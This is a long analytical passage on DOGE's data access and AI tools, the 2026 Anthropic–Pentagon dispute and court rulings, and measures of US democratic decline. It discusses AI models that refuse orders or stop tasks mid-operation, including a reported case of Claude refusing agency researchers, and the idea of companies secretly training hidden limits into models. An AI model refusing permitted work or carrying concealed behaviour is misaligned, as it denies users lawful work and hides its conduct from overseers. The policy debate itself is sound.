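The most serious correction concerned elections. In March 2025 a political advocacy group asked two DOGE employees at Social Security to analyse state voter rolls, aiming to find evidence of fraud and "overturn election results in certain States". One employee signed and returned a "Voter Data Agreement". The agency said it had seen no evidence that the group received any Social Security data. It referred both employees to the office that investigates federal staff for political activity at work, according to FedScoop's *DOGE likely violated order on Social Security data, court filing shows*.

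DOGE staff also shared data through an outside server run by Cloudflare. The agency could not tell what DOGE staff had put there or whether it was still there. They also sent a password-protected file of private records to DOGE associates outside the agency, and could still see some data after Hollander ordered a halt, according to KIOS's *Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026).

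Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, had complained in August 2025 that DOGE had copied the records of more than 300 million people to a cloud server without proper security. The agency denied this, and he resigned shortly afterwards, saying it had forced him out. The corrections make him more credible on DOGE's general conduct, but they don't settle his main claim, because it concerned a cloud environment that the agency itself used.

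Another whistleblower made a more alarming claim that has less support. The Washington Post's *Whistleblower claims ex-DOGE member says he took Social Security data* reports an allegation that a former DOGE engineer told colleagues at his new employer, a government contractor, that he had two Social Security databases and kept at least one on a thumb drive. He allegedly said he expected a presidential pardon if he had broken the law. His lawyer denied any wrongdoing, and neither the Social Security Administration nor the contractor found evidence for the claim. The agency's inspector general began investigating. If the account of the pardon remark is accurate, criminal law may do little to deter people who break it for a president.

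Four days after the April ruling, Hollander let the plaintiffs gather evidence on whether DOGE had defied her earlier orders. The government asked her to withdraw that decision, and on 26 June Hollander (2026), in *AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*, refused. In November the watchdog group American Oversight sued for emails about the databases and the thumb drive, as it announced in American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?*

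### What DOGE used AI for

In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that DOGE staff had looked for spending to cut by putting Education Department data into AI software, which they accessed through Microsoft's cloud service. The data included personal details of people who managed grants. The department said the staff had the necessary clearances and had done nothing improper. The report didn't identify the model, and nobody has published evidence of how accurate it was.

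Much more is known about a tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs, because ProPublica obtained its code and interviewed the engineer who wrote it, Sahil Lavingia. He used an outdated, inexpensive general-purpose model to decide which contracts were "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. He gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which is a few pages. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only a few thousand dollars.

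The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had ended at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a machine used in cancer research. The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before ending them. Lavingia also said that people checked the results, and that he would never advise anyone to run his code and act on its output without checking it. Reviewers may therefore have caught most of the errors, but someone reviewing 2,000 contracts quickly may accept a bad recommendation that looks plausible.

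In July 2025 *The Washington Post* described a DOGE presentation about a third, more ambitious tool, which would use AI to review about 200,000 federal rules and find about 100,000 that the law no longer required. The housing department had already used it on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee there said the tool had misread laws and flagged rules whose wording was correct. The White House said it had not approved any single plan. The article didn't name the model.

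The General Services Administration gave about 1,500 of its staff a chatbot called GSAi in March 2025. Work on it had started before Trump took office, and DOGE sped up its release. The chatbot ran on models from Anthropic and Meta. The agency suggested using it to draft emails, summarise documents and write code, but warned staff not to enter non-public information. One employee told *Wired* that it was about as good as an intern.

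The reports closest to the fear of AI-assisted control are also the most disputed. In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Musk's team was using AI to watch staff communications for hostility to Trump or Musk. The agency called this false and said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE. Reuters relied on people who described what managers had told them, and no document or software confirming their account has become public. NBC News also reported that an AI system would assess federal workers' replies when the government asked them to list five things they had done that week, but Musk denied it.

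None of this work required AI that was better than people. The tools were attractive because they were fast and cheap, and DOGE had a few hundred people trying to review the work of millions. Models have improved greatly since then, so the mistakes of early 2025 are poor evidence of what a similar team could do with AI now. The contract review tool's worst limit, that it read only the first few pages, would be easy to fix.

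### Data, job cuts and automation

There is far more evidence for some of DOGE's reported activities than for others, but accounts often treat access to data, the merging of databases, job cuts and automation as parts of one process.

GAO's findings and the government's own admissions leave little doubt that DOGE gained very broad access to data. The evidence that officials merged databases is weaker but still considerable. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share more unclassified data with one another. The Department of Homeland Security then connected Social Security records to a system for checking immigration status, so that states could check the citizenship of many voters at once. This went well beyond an auditor's access to a database, but no one has shown that DOGE finished building a single database covering everyone in the country.

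Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office, said about 317,000 federal employees would leave in 2025 and 68,000 would join, a net loss of 249,000, or roughly a tenth of the workforce. About half of those who left accepted an offer of several months' pay to resign.

There is hardly any evidence that AI replaced federal officials. An agency with a chatbot and fewer employees may be doing less work, and in September 2025 the General Services Administration asked hundreds of the people it had laid off to come back. Social Security is a more plausible case, since it planned to cut its staff from 57,000 to 50,000 and expanded the use of an AI agent that answers phone calls, but people still decided disputed claims. In Salvaggio's view, AI served as an excuse for cuts, which could be true even if AI didn't do the work. But the resignation offer that so many employees accepted didn't rely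 on promises about AI.

Spending fell much less than DOGE claimed. Its website reported $215 billion in total savings, including $110 billion from ending contracts, grants and leases. In *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), GAO found that some of the savings were wrong or lacked evidence, including $1.7 billion from a military health contract that the government had neither ended nor reduced. DOGE also claimed $113 million in savings from leases, but its own entries added up to only $53.5 million.

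Federal agencies committed $1.97 trillion to contracts, grants and leases in fiscal year 2024 and $2.04 trillion in 2025, an increase of 3.5%. That increase is hard to reconcile with the $2 trillion in savings that Musk once promised, though it doesn't prove that DOGE saved nothing, because the total could have risen even more without it.

### How DOGE ended

Musk left in May 2025. By November, Kupor was saying that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body, according to PYMNTS's *DOGE Disbands With 8 Months Remaining in Charter* (2025). The personnel office had taken over most of its functions. The temporary organisation closed on 4 July 2026 under an order that left the renamed DOGE Service in place. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026) reported that many of DOGE's staff still worked in government.

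GAO struggled to find out who they were and what they had done. Ten agencies did not supply the information it requested, and the White House provided neither training records nor financial disclosures. NOTUS's *Congress' Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* reported that GAO also complained about Musk's lack of cooperation. A lack of evidence that the people who controlled the data misused it is only mildly reassuring when they won't answer Congress's auditor.

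### An early form of AI-assisted control?

The political scientist Allison Stanger, among others, saw DOGE as more than a cost-cutting exercise. In *Efficiency − or empire?*, she compared Musk to the East India Company, which began with a trading monopoly and gradually acquired the powers of a government. Musk controlled companies that depended on federal contracts and that federal agencies regulated, and he could now influence those agencies' budgets and staff. One of them, the road safety regulator, had repeatedly investigated Tesla's self-driving software.

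Stanger's concern about AI in *DOGE threat* was that Musk also owned xAI. She argued that government records could give an AI company an enormous advantage because they show what people actually do. Medical records, for instance, connect treatments to their results across whole populations, while social media posts mostly show what people say about their health. Some DOGE staff also worked for Musk's companies, so the data could have left government through them.

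The White House said that nobody was using the data to train Musk's models, and no public evidence contradicts this. Stanger noted that Grok's answers did not clearly rule it out, but that is very weak evidence, because chatbots' answers about their own training data are generally unreliable. Her point about incentives is better, because outsiders could not check whether Musk obeyed the law that forbids special government employees from taking part in decisions that affect their own financial interests.

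Bruce Schneier argued in *Testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* that keeping data in separate agencies protects people from their government as well as from thieves. A tax official can see someone's income and a veterans' hospital can see their psychiatric history, but neither can easily see both. Someone who can combine these records can find people to blackmail, including judges, legislators and their families.

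Searching through so much data used to take many people, and some might have objected or told a journalist. AI makes the search cheaper, Schneier argued, so a government could watch everybody. Such surveillance is more directly linked to AI-enabled coups than anything DOGE did with its contract reviewer. Even without robot soldiers, a president could threaten a senator with her medical records if he had the records, a system that could find the damaging ones and a few people willing to use them.

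Some of Schneier's examples are less certain than he made them sound. He told Congress that someone with a Russian internet address had tried to log in with DOGE staffers' passwords at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between workers and employers. This claim came from a whistleblower. According to the Daily Herald, GAO later found that DOGE had not accessed the board's systems, but it examined only a limited period to avoid overlapping with an inspector general's investigation of the whistleblower's claims.

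### The case for lawful presidential direction

The administration's defence begins with the fact that Americans elected Trump, not Lebryk. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, and Trump's order on spending said he wanted government employees to be "accountable to the American public" (Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) reproduces the text). On this view, a civil servant who keeps the president's appointees out of a payment system is defying the voters. Career officials can also refuse for bad reasons, such as protecting a wasteful programme or their own influence.

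There was also waste to find, as GAO estimated that agencies had made $162 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2024. People asked to modernise old computer systems will often need access to them. Supporters also think that DOGE's effects will outlast it. Kupor wrote that DOGE had "catalyzed" changes that agencies would make permanent, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOGE closes eight months early, but principles remain 'alive and well'* (2025).

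This is a good argument for letting an elected president choose who runs the payment systems, but a much weaker defence of how DOGE handled Social Security data. Looking for fraud did not require sharing records on an outside server, and a signed agreement to help people who wanted to overturn elections had nothing to do with efficiency. The government could probably have accepted Hollander's limits and still caught most of the fraud it was looking for.

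### What the refusals achieved

The argument about singular loyalty, in which an institution's AI obeys one leader above law and rules, assumes that their need for human helpers now restrains leaders. DOGE suggests that this need restrains them less than one might hope when an action takes only one signature. Lebryk and King delayed DOGE by days or weeks, and Trump didn't need AI to get around them.

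But keeping an agency running depends much more on people. One appointee can open a database to DOGE, but processing disability claims takes thousands of trained staff. Nothing in DOGE's record shows that AI could do that work in 2025.

The officials who objected also informed the courts and the public. The former acting chief of staff's sworn account helped Hollander understand how unusual DOGE's requests were, and Borges told the public about the copied database. Such officials may be unable to stop a president, but they make it harder for him to act in secret, which gives courts, Congress and voters a chance to respond. An AI system that obeyed only the agency's head would not give such information to a court or the public, and its use could leave fewer people who knew enough to complain.

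### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes a way to keep some of this protection if AI does take over officials' work. It argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for demand them. This matters especially in government, it says, because a leader could otherwise use loyal AI agents to carry out illegal orders, and the threat of prison would not deter them.

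The main difficulty for an AI system doing an official's job is deciding what the law requires before a court has ruled. In February 2025, no court had ruled on whether DOGE could see Social Security records. By late March a judge had forbidden it, and in June the Supreme Court allowed it while the case continued. An AI system could have followed each court order. Deciding what to do on the first day would have been much harder, because the answer depended on whether DOGE "needed" the records.

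An AI could defer to the government's lawyers, but a president can appoint lawyers who will give it the answers he wants. If it instead follows its own reading of the law, a company's software can overrule an elected president on questions that divide judges, which many people who disliked DOGE would also dislike.

An AI that refused only clearly illegal orders, such as an order to use data that a judge had just placed off limits, would avoid some of this trouble. In doubtful cases it could obey but keep a record that the agency's head could not delete. That would have helped at the Treasury, where nobody logged what the DOGE employee saw over other people's shoulders. But somebody independent would have to read the record, and Trump had fired more than a dozen inspectors general in his first week.

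Using the same AI everywhere could also make it less likely that anyone refuses an illegal order. Suppose 20 officials each have an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If copies of one AI model with the same 10% chance hold all 20 posts, they will probably all refuse or all obey, so the chance of any refusal could be as low as 10%.

Yet differences among officials also helped Trump. When King resisted, he could look for someone more willing, like Dudek. If an AI model reliably refused an illegal order, every copy of it would refuse, so a president would have to retrain the model or replace it with another. That could make its refusal harder to get around than a person's. A law requiring government AI to refuse illegal orders would therefore also have to restrict who can retrain or replace the model, and make those changes visible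 to Congress or the courts.

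## Can a company refuse the government, and should it? Anthropic and the Pentagon

The officials who tried to keep DOGE out of federal computers soon lost their posts, and Trump found others to give it access. In 2026 a company, Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that act without human control. The government then tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal work and from every military contractor. Two courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

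### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had its own version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions were only contractual, and Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical way to enforce them.

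In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

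Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, American agencies have bought records of people's movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant. A few analysts could study only a few people this way, but AI could combine such records into a profile of every citizen, and each purchase might still be lawful.

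According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who could forbid these uses than about what the military should do.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

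Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. They make more sense as bargaining, with the first putting Anthropic's sales at risk and the second its control over its own product.

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and administrations have mostly used it to put their orders ahead of other customers'. It is much less clear that a president can use it to change a supplier's terms or make a company retrain a model. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the courts never had to decide.

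On 26 February Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have stopped an airline that carries troops from using Claude to answer passengers' questions. The government later conceded in court that no statute let Hegseth impose that ban.

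The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. In a four-page memo justifying it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said they were "very close". The Pentagon also kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

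### OpenAI's agreement and the employees' response

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement included two principles close to Anthropic's: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force.

But OpenAI had accepted the clause that Anthropic refused. Its contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. The parts OpenAI published barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI relied more on practical safeguards. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind its own safety systems, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. After several days of criticism, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic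 and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost a customer to OpenAI. A filter that OpenAI runs might restrain the Pentagon better than a promise that Anthropic could not check. But if the filter blocks only what the contract forbids, and the contract forbids little beyond what the law already does, the filter adds little protection against lawful surveillance. Outsiders can't tell how much it blocks without seeing the full contract.

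Many employees of rival companies took Anthropic's side. Hundreds at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to hold to the same two limits, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal. Employees of both companies also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, 38 people from major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly debating AI's risks. These protests were much less damaging to their employers than the threat of mass resignation that brought Altman back in 2023.

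### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two suits because disputes under the two statutes go to different courts. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair procedure, and misused the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252.

That statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress was thinking of hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Anthropic also rebutted Michael's technical fear by showing that it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government did not dispute this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody fully understands.

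The remaining reason was distrust, which Lin thought came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The First Amendment therefore required the government to prove that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, and Lin found that it had not proved this.

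The timing is weaker evidence than the memo, because the designation also came as soon as the negotiations failed. But a contract dispute alone doesn't explain why Trump banned Claude at agencies that had no part in it, or why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

Lin didn't order the Pentagon to buy Claude and said it was free to choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

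### The appeals court's ruling in Washington

The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to designations under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, three of its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered Anthropic's challenge. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

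On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq, the statute covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" to mean simply arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully. Anthropic could therefore be a supply-chain risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to the opinion as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

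On this reading, Anthropic can manipulate a model on the battlefield without having access to it, because it has already shaped the model in training. A Claude that has learned to avoid certain kinds of harm might refuse a task or stop halfway through it, even if nobody at Anthropic intervenes. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

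The court had some evidence for this. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe. Lin gave the government's examples much less weight. The researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. She described only one incident involving an operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude but had done nothing to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

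The general worry is sounder than the examples, because nobody can yet prove that a model will follow every lawful order in combat. But this is true of every company's models, and OpenAI's agreement includes a safety system that can block requests. If the Pentagon excludes only Anthropic, unpredictability alone can't be the reason. The Pentagon's defenders could answer that it makes sense to worry more about a supplier that has publicly listed lawful tasks its AI shouldn't do.

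The majority also found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation, which it attributed to the company's refusal of a contract term. The Pentagon did not give the advance notice that the statute requires, but the judges called this harmless because Anthropic's answers would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That is an odd test of fairness, because it protects a company least when the official deciding its case has already made up his mind.

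Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the statute at "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the same reasoning would cover a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without enough protection.

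The courts could both be right about what the statutes mean, because the statutes are worded differently, but it is much harder to see how both could be right about the motive. The same man made both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its active judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also repeated its complaints about notice and retaliation. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back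 Anthropic*.

Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump sided with the Pentagon and quoted Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. Those warnings can support either side, because a technology that dangerous may be too important for a company to set the terms of its use, but also too dangerous for the company to hand over without any terms.

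On 18 November the government told the court that the case raised no legal question broad enough for a rehearing. Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full D.C. Circuit probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by 3 December.

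Until the court acts, Lin's order protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies, and the September ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from military contracts. Defence contractors can generally still use Claude for work unrelated to those contracts. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said the company was still "definitely" a risk.

### The case for elected control

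Voters elect a president and Congress to decide how the country fights, and those officials answer for the results. Amodei was not elected, and few people think a contractor like Lockheed Martin should choose the targets for its missiles. After the April ruling in the government's favor, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

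This argument can persuade even people who share Anthropic's views on surveillance, because the next company might have worse views. Suppose a chief executive with large investments in China decided that his company's AI must not help defend Taiwan. Most people who cheered Anthropic would want the government to overrule him or quickly find another supplier. But a right to refuse means little if it depends on others approving of the reason, so anyone who defends Anthropic's right has to accept that other companies will use theirs badly.

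Restrictions can also delay the military in an emergency. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack by a swarm of drones would not have time to call. Anthropic says that it never asked for a role in operational decisions, and Lin found no evidence of one beyond the usage limits. Even so, someone has to decide whether a particular weapon counts as autonomous, and the military could reasonably want assurance in advance that a company lawyer won't make that decision.

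In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier taking on essential military work while keeping control over lawful uses. The Pentagon may also inherit restrictions it never agreed to if a contractor builds a targeting system on Claude. Michael told CNBC that the companies in his supply chain are weapons developers, so a model they can't use for weapons is a risk to that chain. He listed weapons development and battlefield management among the uses Anthropic forbids, which is more than the two exceptions Lin described.

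These are good reasons to buy from someone else and to tell contractors to do the same in military work, but they don't justify banning Claude from the Treasury.

### The case for a supplier that can refuse

The phrase "all lawful uses" gives a company's leaders no say in what counts as lawful. In practice, the government's lawyers decide that first, and a president can choose those lawyers for the answers they will give. Courts may then take months or years to review the decision, as in the dispute over DOGE's access to Social Security records.

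Some dangerous uses of AI may be legal. In early 2026, no American statute banned autonomous weapons outright, and the main limits were in Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite. In an essay that January, Amodei called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" because he feared that surveillance and autonomous weapons could lead to "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

But in the negotiations, he argued mostly that Claude wasn't reliable enough to be used in weapons. That argument gets weaker as AI improves, while the argument about coups gets stronger. An autonomous weapon that makes many mistakes endangers everyone near it, but people plotting a coup can't rely on it. If it worked perfectly, they could use it to replace soldiers who might have refused to fire on a crowd. If Anthropic dropped its restriction as soon as Claude became reliable enough, it would help remove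 the check that soldiers' refusal provides, at the time when that check mattered most.

A supplier's refusal can replace some of the protection that soldiers and officials now provide, but only if the company learns what the government is doing. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude Gov, so if a president had quietly broken the contract, the company might never have known to object.

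### Who is concentrating power?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military. The accusation has some truth, because very few companies make frontier AI and a handful of founders control most of Anthropic's shareholder votes. If the armed forces came to depend on one company, its terms of service could limit national policy as effectively as a law, even though nobody voted for them.

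Anthropic's supporters can make the opposite accusation that the president tried to use his control of federal spending to break a company that had publicly disagreed with him, and that Hegseth extended the punishment to its private customers. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. At a hearing, Lin asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

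Both accusations can be true. A company that refuses to sell can stop the government from using its product for some purpose, but it can't make soldiers do anything, and the government can buy from another supplier. A president who can compel or ruin any supplier can get AI for purposes that no company would freely have supported. The president's power is therefore the more worrying one for the risk of a coup, at least while there are several suppliers.

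The comparison changes if companies can secretly shape how military AI behaves. The D.C. Circuit's concern about training applies much more strongly to a secret loyalty than to a published contract term. If a company openly says what its model won't do, the customer can plan around those limits or buy another model. Punishing companies for refusing openly could push them to agree in public and secretly build their limits into the model, which would be worse for the Pentagon and for everyone else.

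### When another company will say yes

A company's refusal is less effective when it has competitors, because a president can turn to them instead. If four companies could each supply what a president wants, and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, there would still be about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one would agree. Having several AI companies does, however, make it harder for any one chief executive to seize power.

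By that standard, Anthropic's refusal mostly failed. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon the same night, and by November, according to Michael, the military no longer used Claude for war. If the government ever wanted a model for the two uses Anthropic forbade, it could ask other companies.

Refusal did have effects. Replacing Claude took months, even though the government wanted it gone. The public learned that the Pentagon wanted no contractual limits beyond the law, and OpenAI strengthened its wording on surveillance while people were paying attention. The government also kept dealing with Anthropic when the company had something nobody else could match. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

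A company's refusal has the most effect when its AI is much better than everyone else's. That is also when the company is most dangerous, because its leaders would have few rivals to restrain them. A refusal by several equally good companies would be safer but harder to arrange, because competitors who agree on the terms they will offer a customer risk breaking antitrust law. The companies' employees can campaign together, as some did in March.

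Anthropic also had unusual means to resist. It told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, yet it had enough private customers to fight two lawsuits and go public in the same year. A start-up that earned most of its money from the Pentagon would probably have signed. Other companies saw the consequences of refusing and may give way before a dispute becomes public.

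Congress could write Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, and neither side's position requires a company to set them. The limits would then come from elected officials, as the Pentagon's defenders want, and the government could not avoid them by changing supplier. They would also still apply if Anthropic dropped its own restrictions, which it could do in its next contract without asking anyone.

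## Would courts, Congress and elections stop a power grab?

Anthropic could resist the Pentagon partly because it could sue. A president attempting a power grab would also face courts, Congress, state governments and voters. If those checks were already weak, the president would need less help from AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a power grab has to get past five independent checks, each with a 50% chance of stopping it. It succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), and AI that defeats one of the checks raises that to about 6%. If democratic backsliding has already removed three of the five, the power grab succeeds 25% of the time without AI and 50% with it. The same AI therefore adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of success in the healthy country and 25 in the damaged one. Real checks depend on one another, which probably makes the damage from backsliding worse, because a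 court order has little effect if nobody will enforce it.

Gradual backsliding also makes resistance harder to organise. On the day of a military coup, every officer knows he has to choose a side. When an elected leader removes checks one by one, each step can look too small to resign over, and officials considering it see their colleagues stay. Elections are a partial exception because they give everyone the same date on which to object.

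### How experts rate American democracy

V-Dem, a research institute based in Sweden, typically has five or more experts on a country rate each of several hundred features of its politics, such as how much the government censors the media. It combines the ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1, including a liberal democracy index that covers elections, individual rights and limits on the executive. The US score on this index fell from 0.75 at the end of 2024 to 0.57 a year later, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62. Of the index's more than 25,000 yearly country scores, which go back to 1789, only 36 fell further from the previous year. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) no longer classes the US as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years.

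The largest falls were in the ratings for oversight of the executive, congressional investigations, censorship and academic freedom. Ratings of how the US runs its elections hardly changed, but V-Dem updates them only in election years, so the 2025 score was still based on the 2024 vote.

Freedom House (2026), an American group that promotes democracy, was much less alarmed. It still counts the US as "Free", though the country's score out of 100 fell by three points in 2025. It attributed the drop to executive dominance, a dysfunctional legislature, pressure on free expression and weaker safeguards against corruption. Its analysts propose the scores, and outside advisers and regional specialists check them.

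Bright Line Watch asks political scientists at American universities several times a year to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. Its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the average fell from 67 just before Trump's second term to 53 in April 2025, then recovered half of the loss. In July 2026, the 568 experts rated the US the same as Mexico, which they had recently given a 60, and well below Britain at 83.

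| Measure | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.57 (end of 2025) |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy | 0 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.74 (end of 2025) |
| Freedom House | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | 81 (for 2025) |
| Bright Line Watch | 0 to 100 | 67 (November) | 53 (April) | 60 (July 2026) |

In 2025, the US score fell by 18% of the scale on V-Dem's index and 3% on Freedom House's. Part of the difference comes from how the scores are calculated. Freedom House adds up points, whereas V-Dem's liberal index partly multiplies a country's electoral score by its score for checks and rights, so a country that gets worse on both loses more. A fourth measure, from the Economist Intelligence Unit, fell only from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10, according to Pew Research Center. All four measures show that American democracy weakened in 2025, but the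 size of the decline varies widely between them.

### Are the raters too gloomy?

In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that experts might have become more pessimistic while democracy around the world had changed much less. They looked at facts that need little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits and how many journalists are in prison, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Repeatedly reading about backsliding might have made experts more likely to see it.

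V-Dem's researchers disputed that their experts had become harsher, and said such counts miss much of what elected leaders now do to weaken democracy. Counts of jailed journalists and election results, for example, would not show that a broadcaster had dropped a critical programme because it feared for its licence.

There is some evidence that the American experts are too pessimistic. Bright Line Watch corrects their forecasts for a "record of excess pessimism". In July 2026, 41% of them said the US had unfair elections and weak checks on power. Four months later, the president's party lost both houses of Congress. An opposition that is far enough ahead can win even an unfair election, and only 4% of the experts thought that district boundaries were fair to both parties. But the result shows that voters were still at least one strong check on a sitting president.

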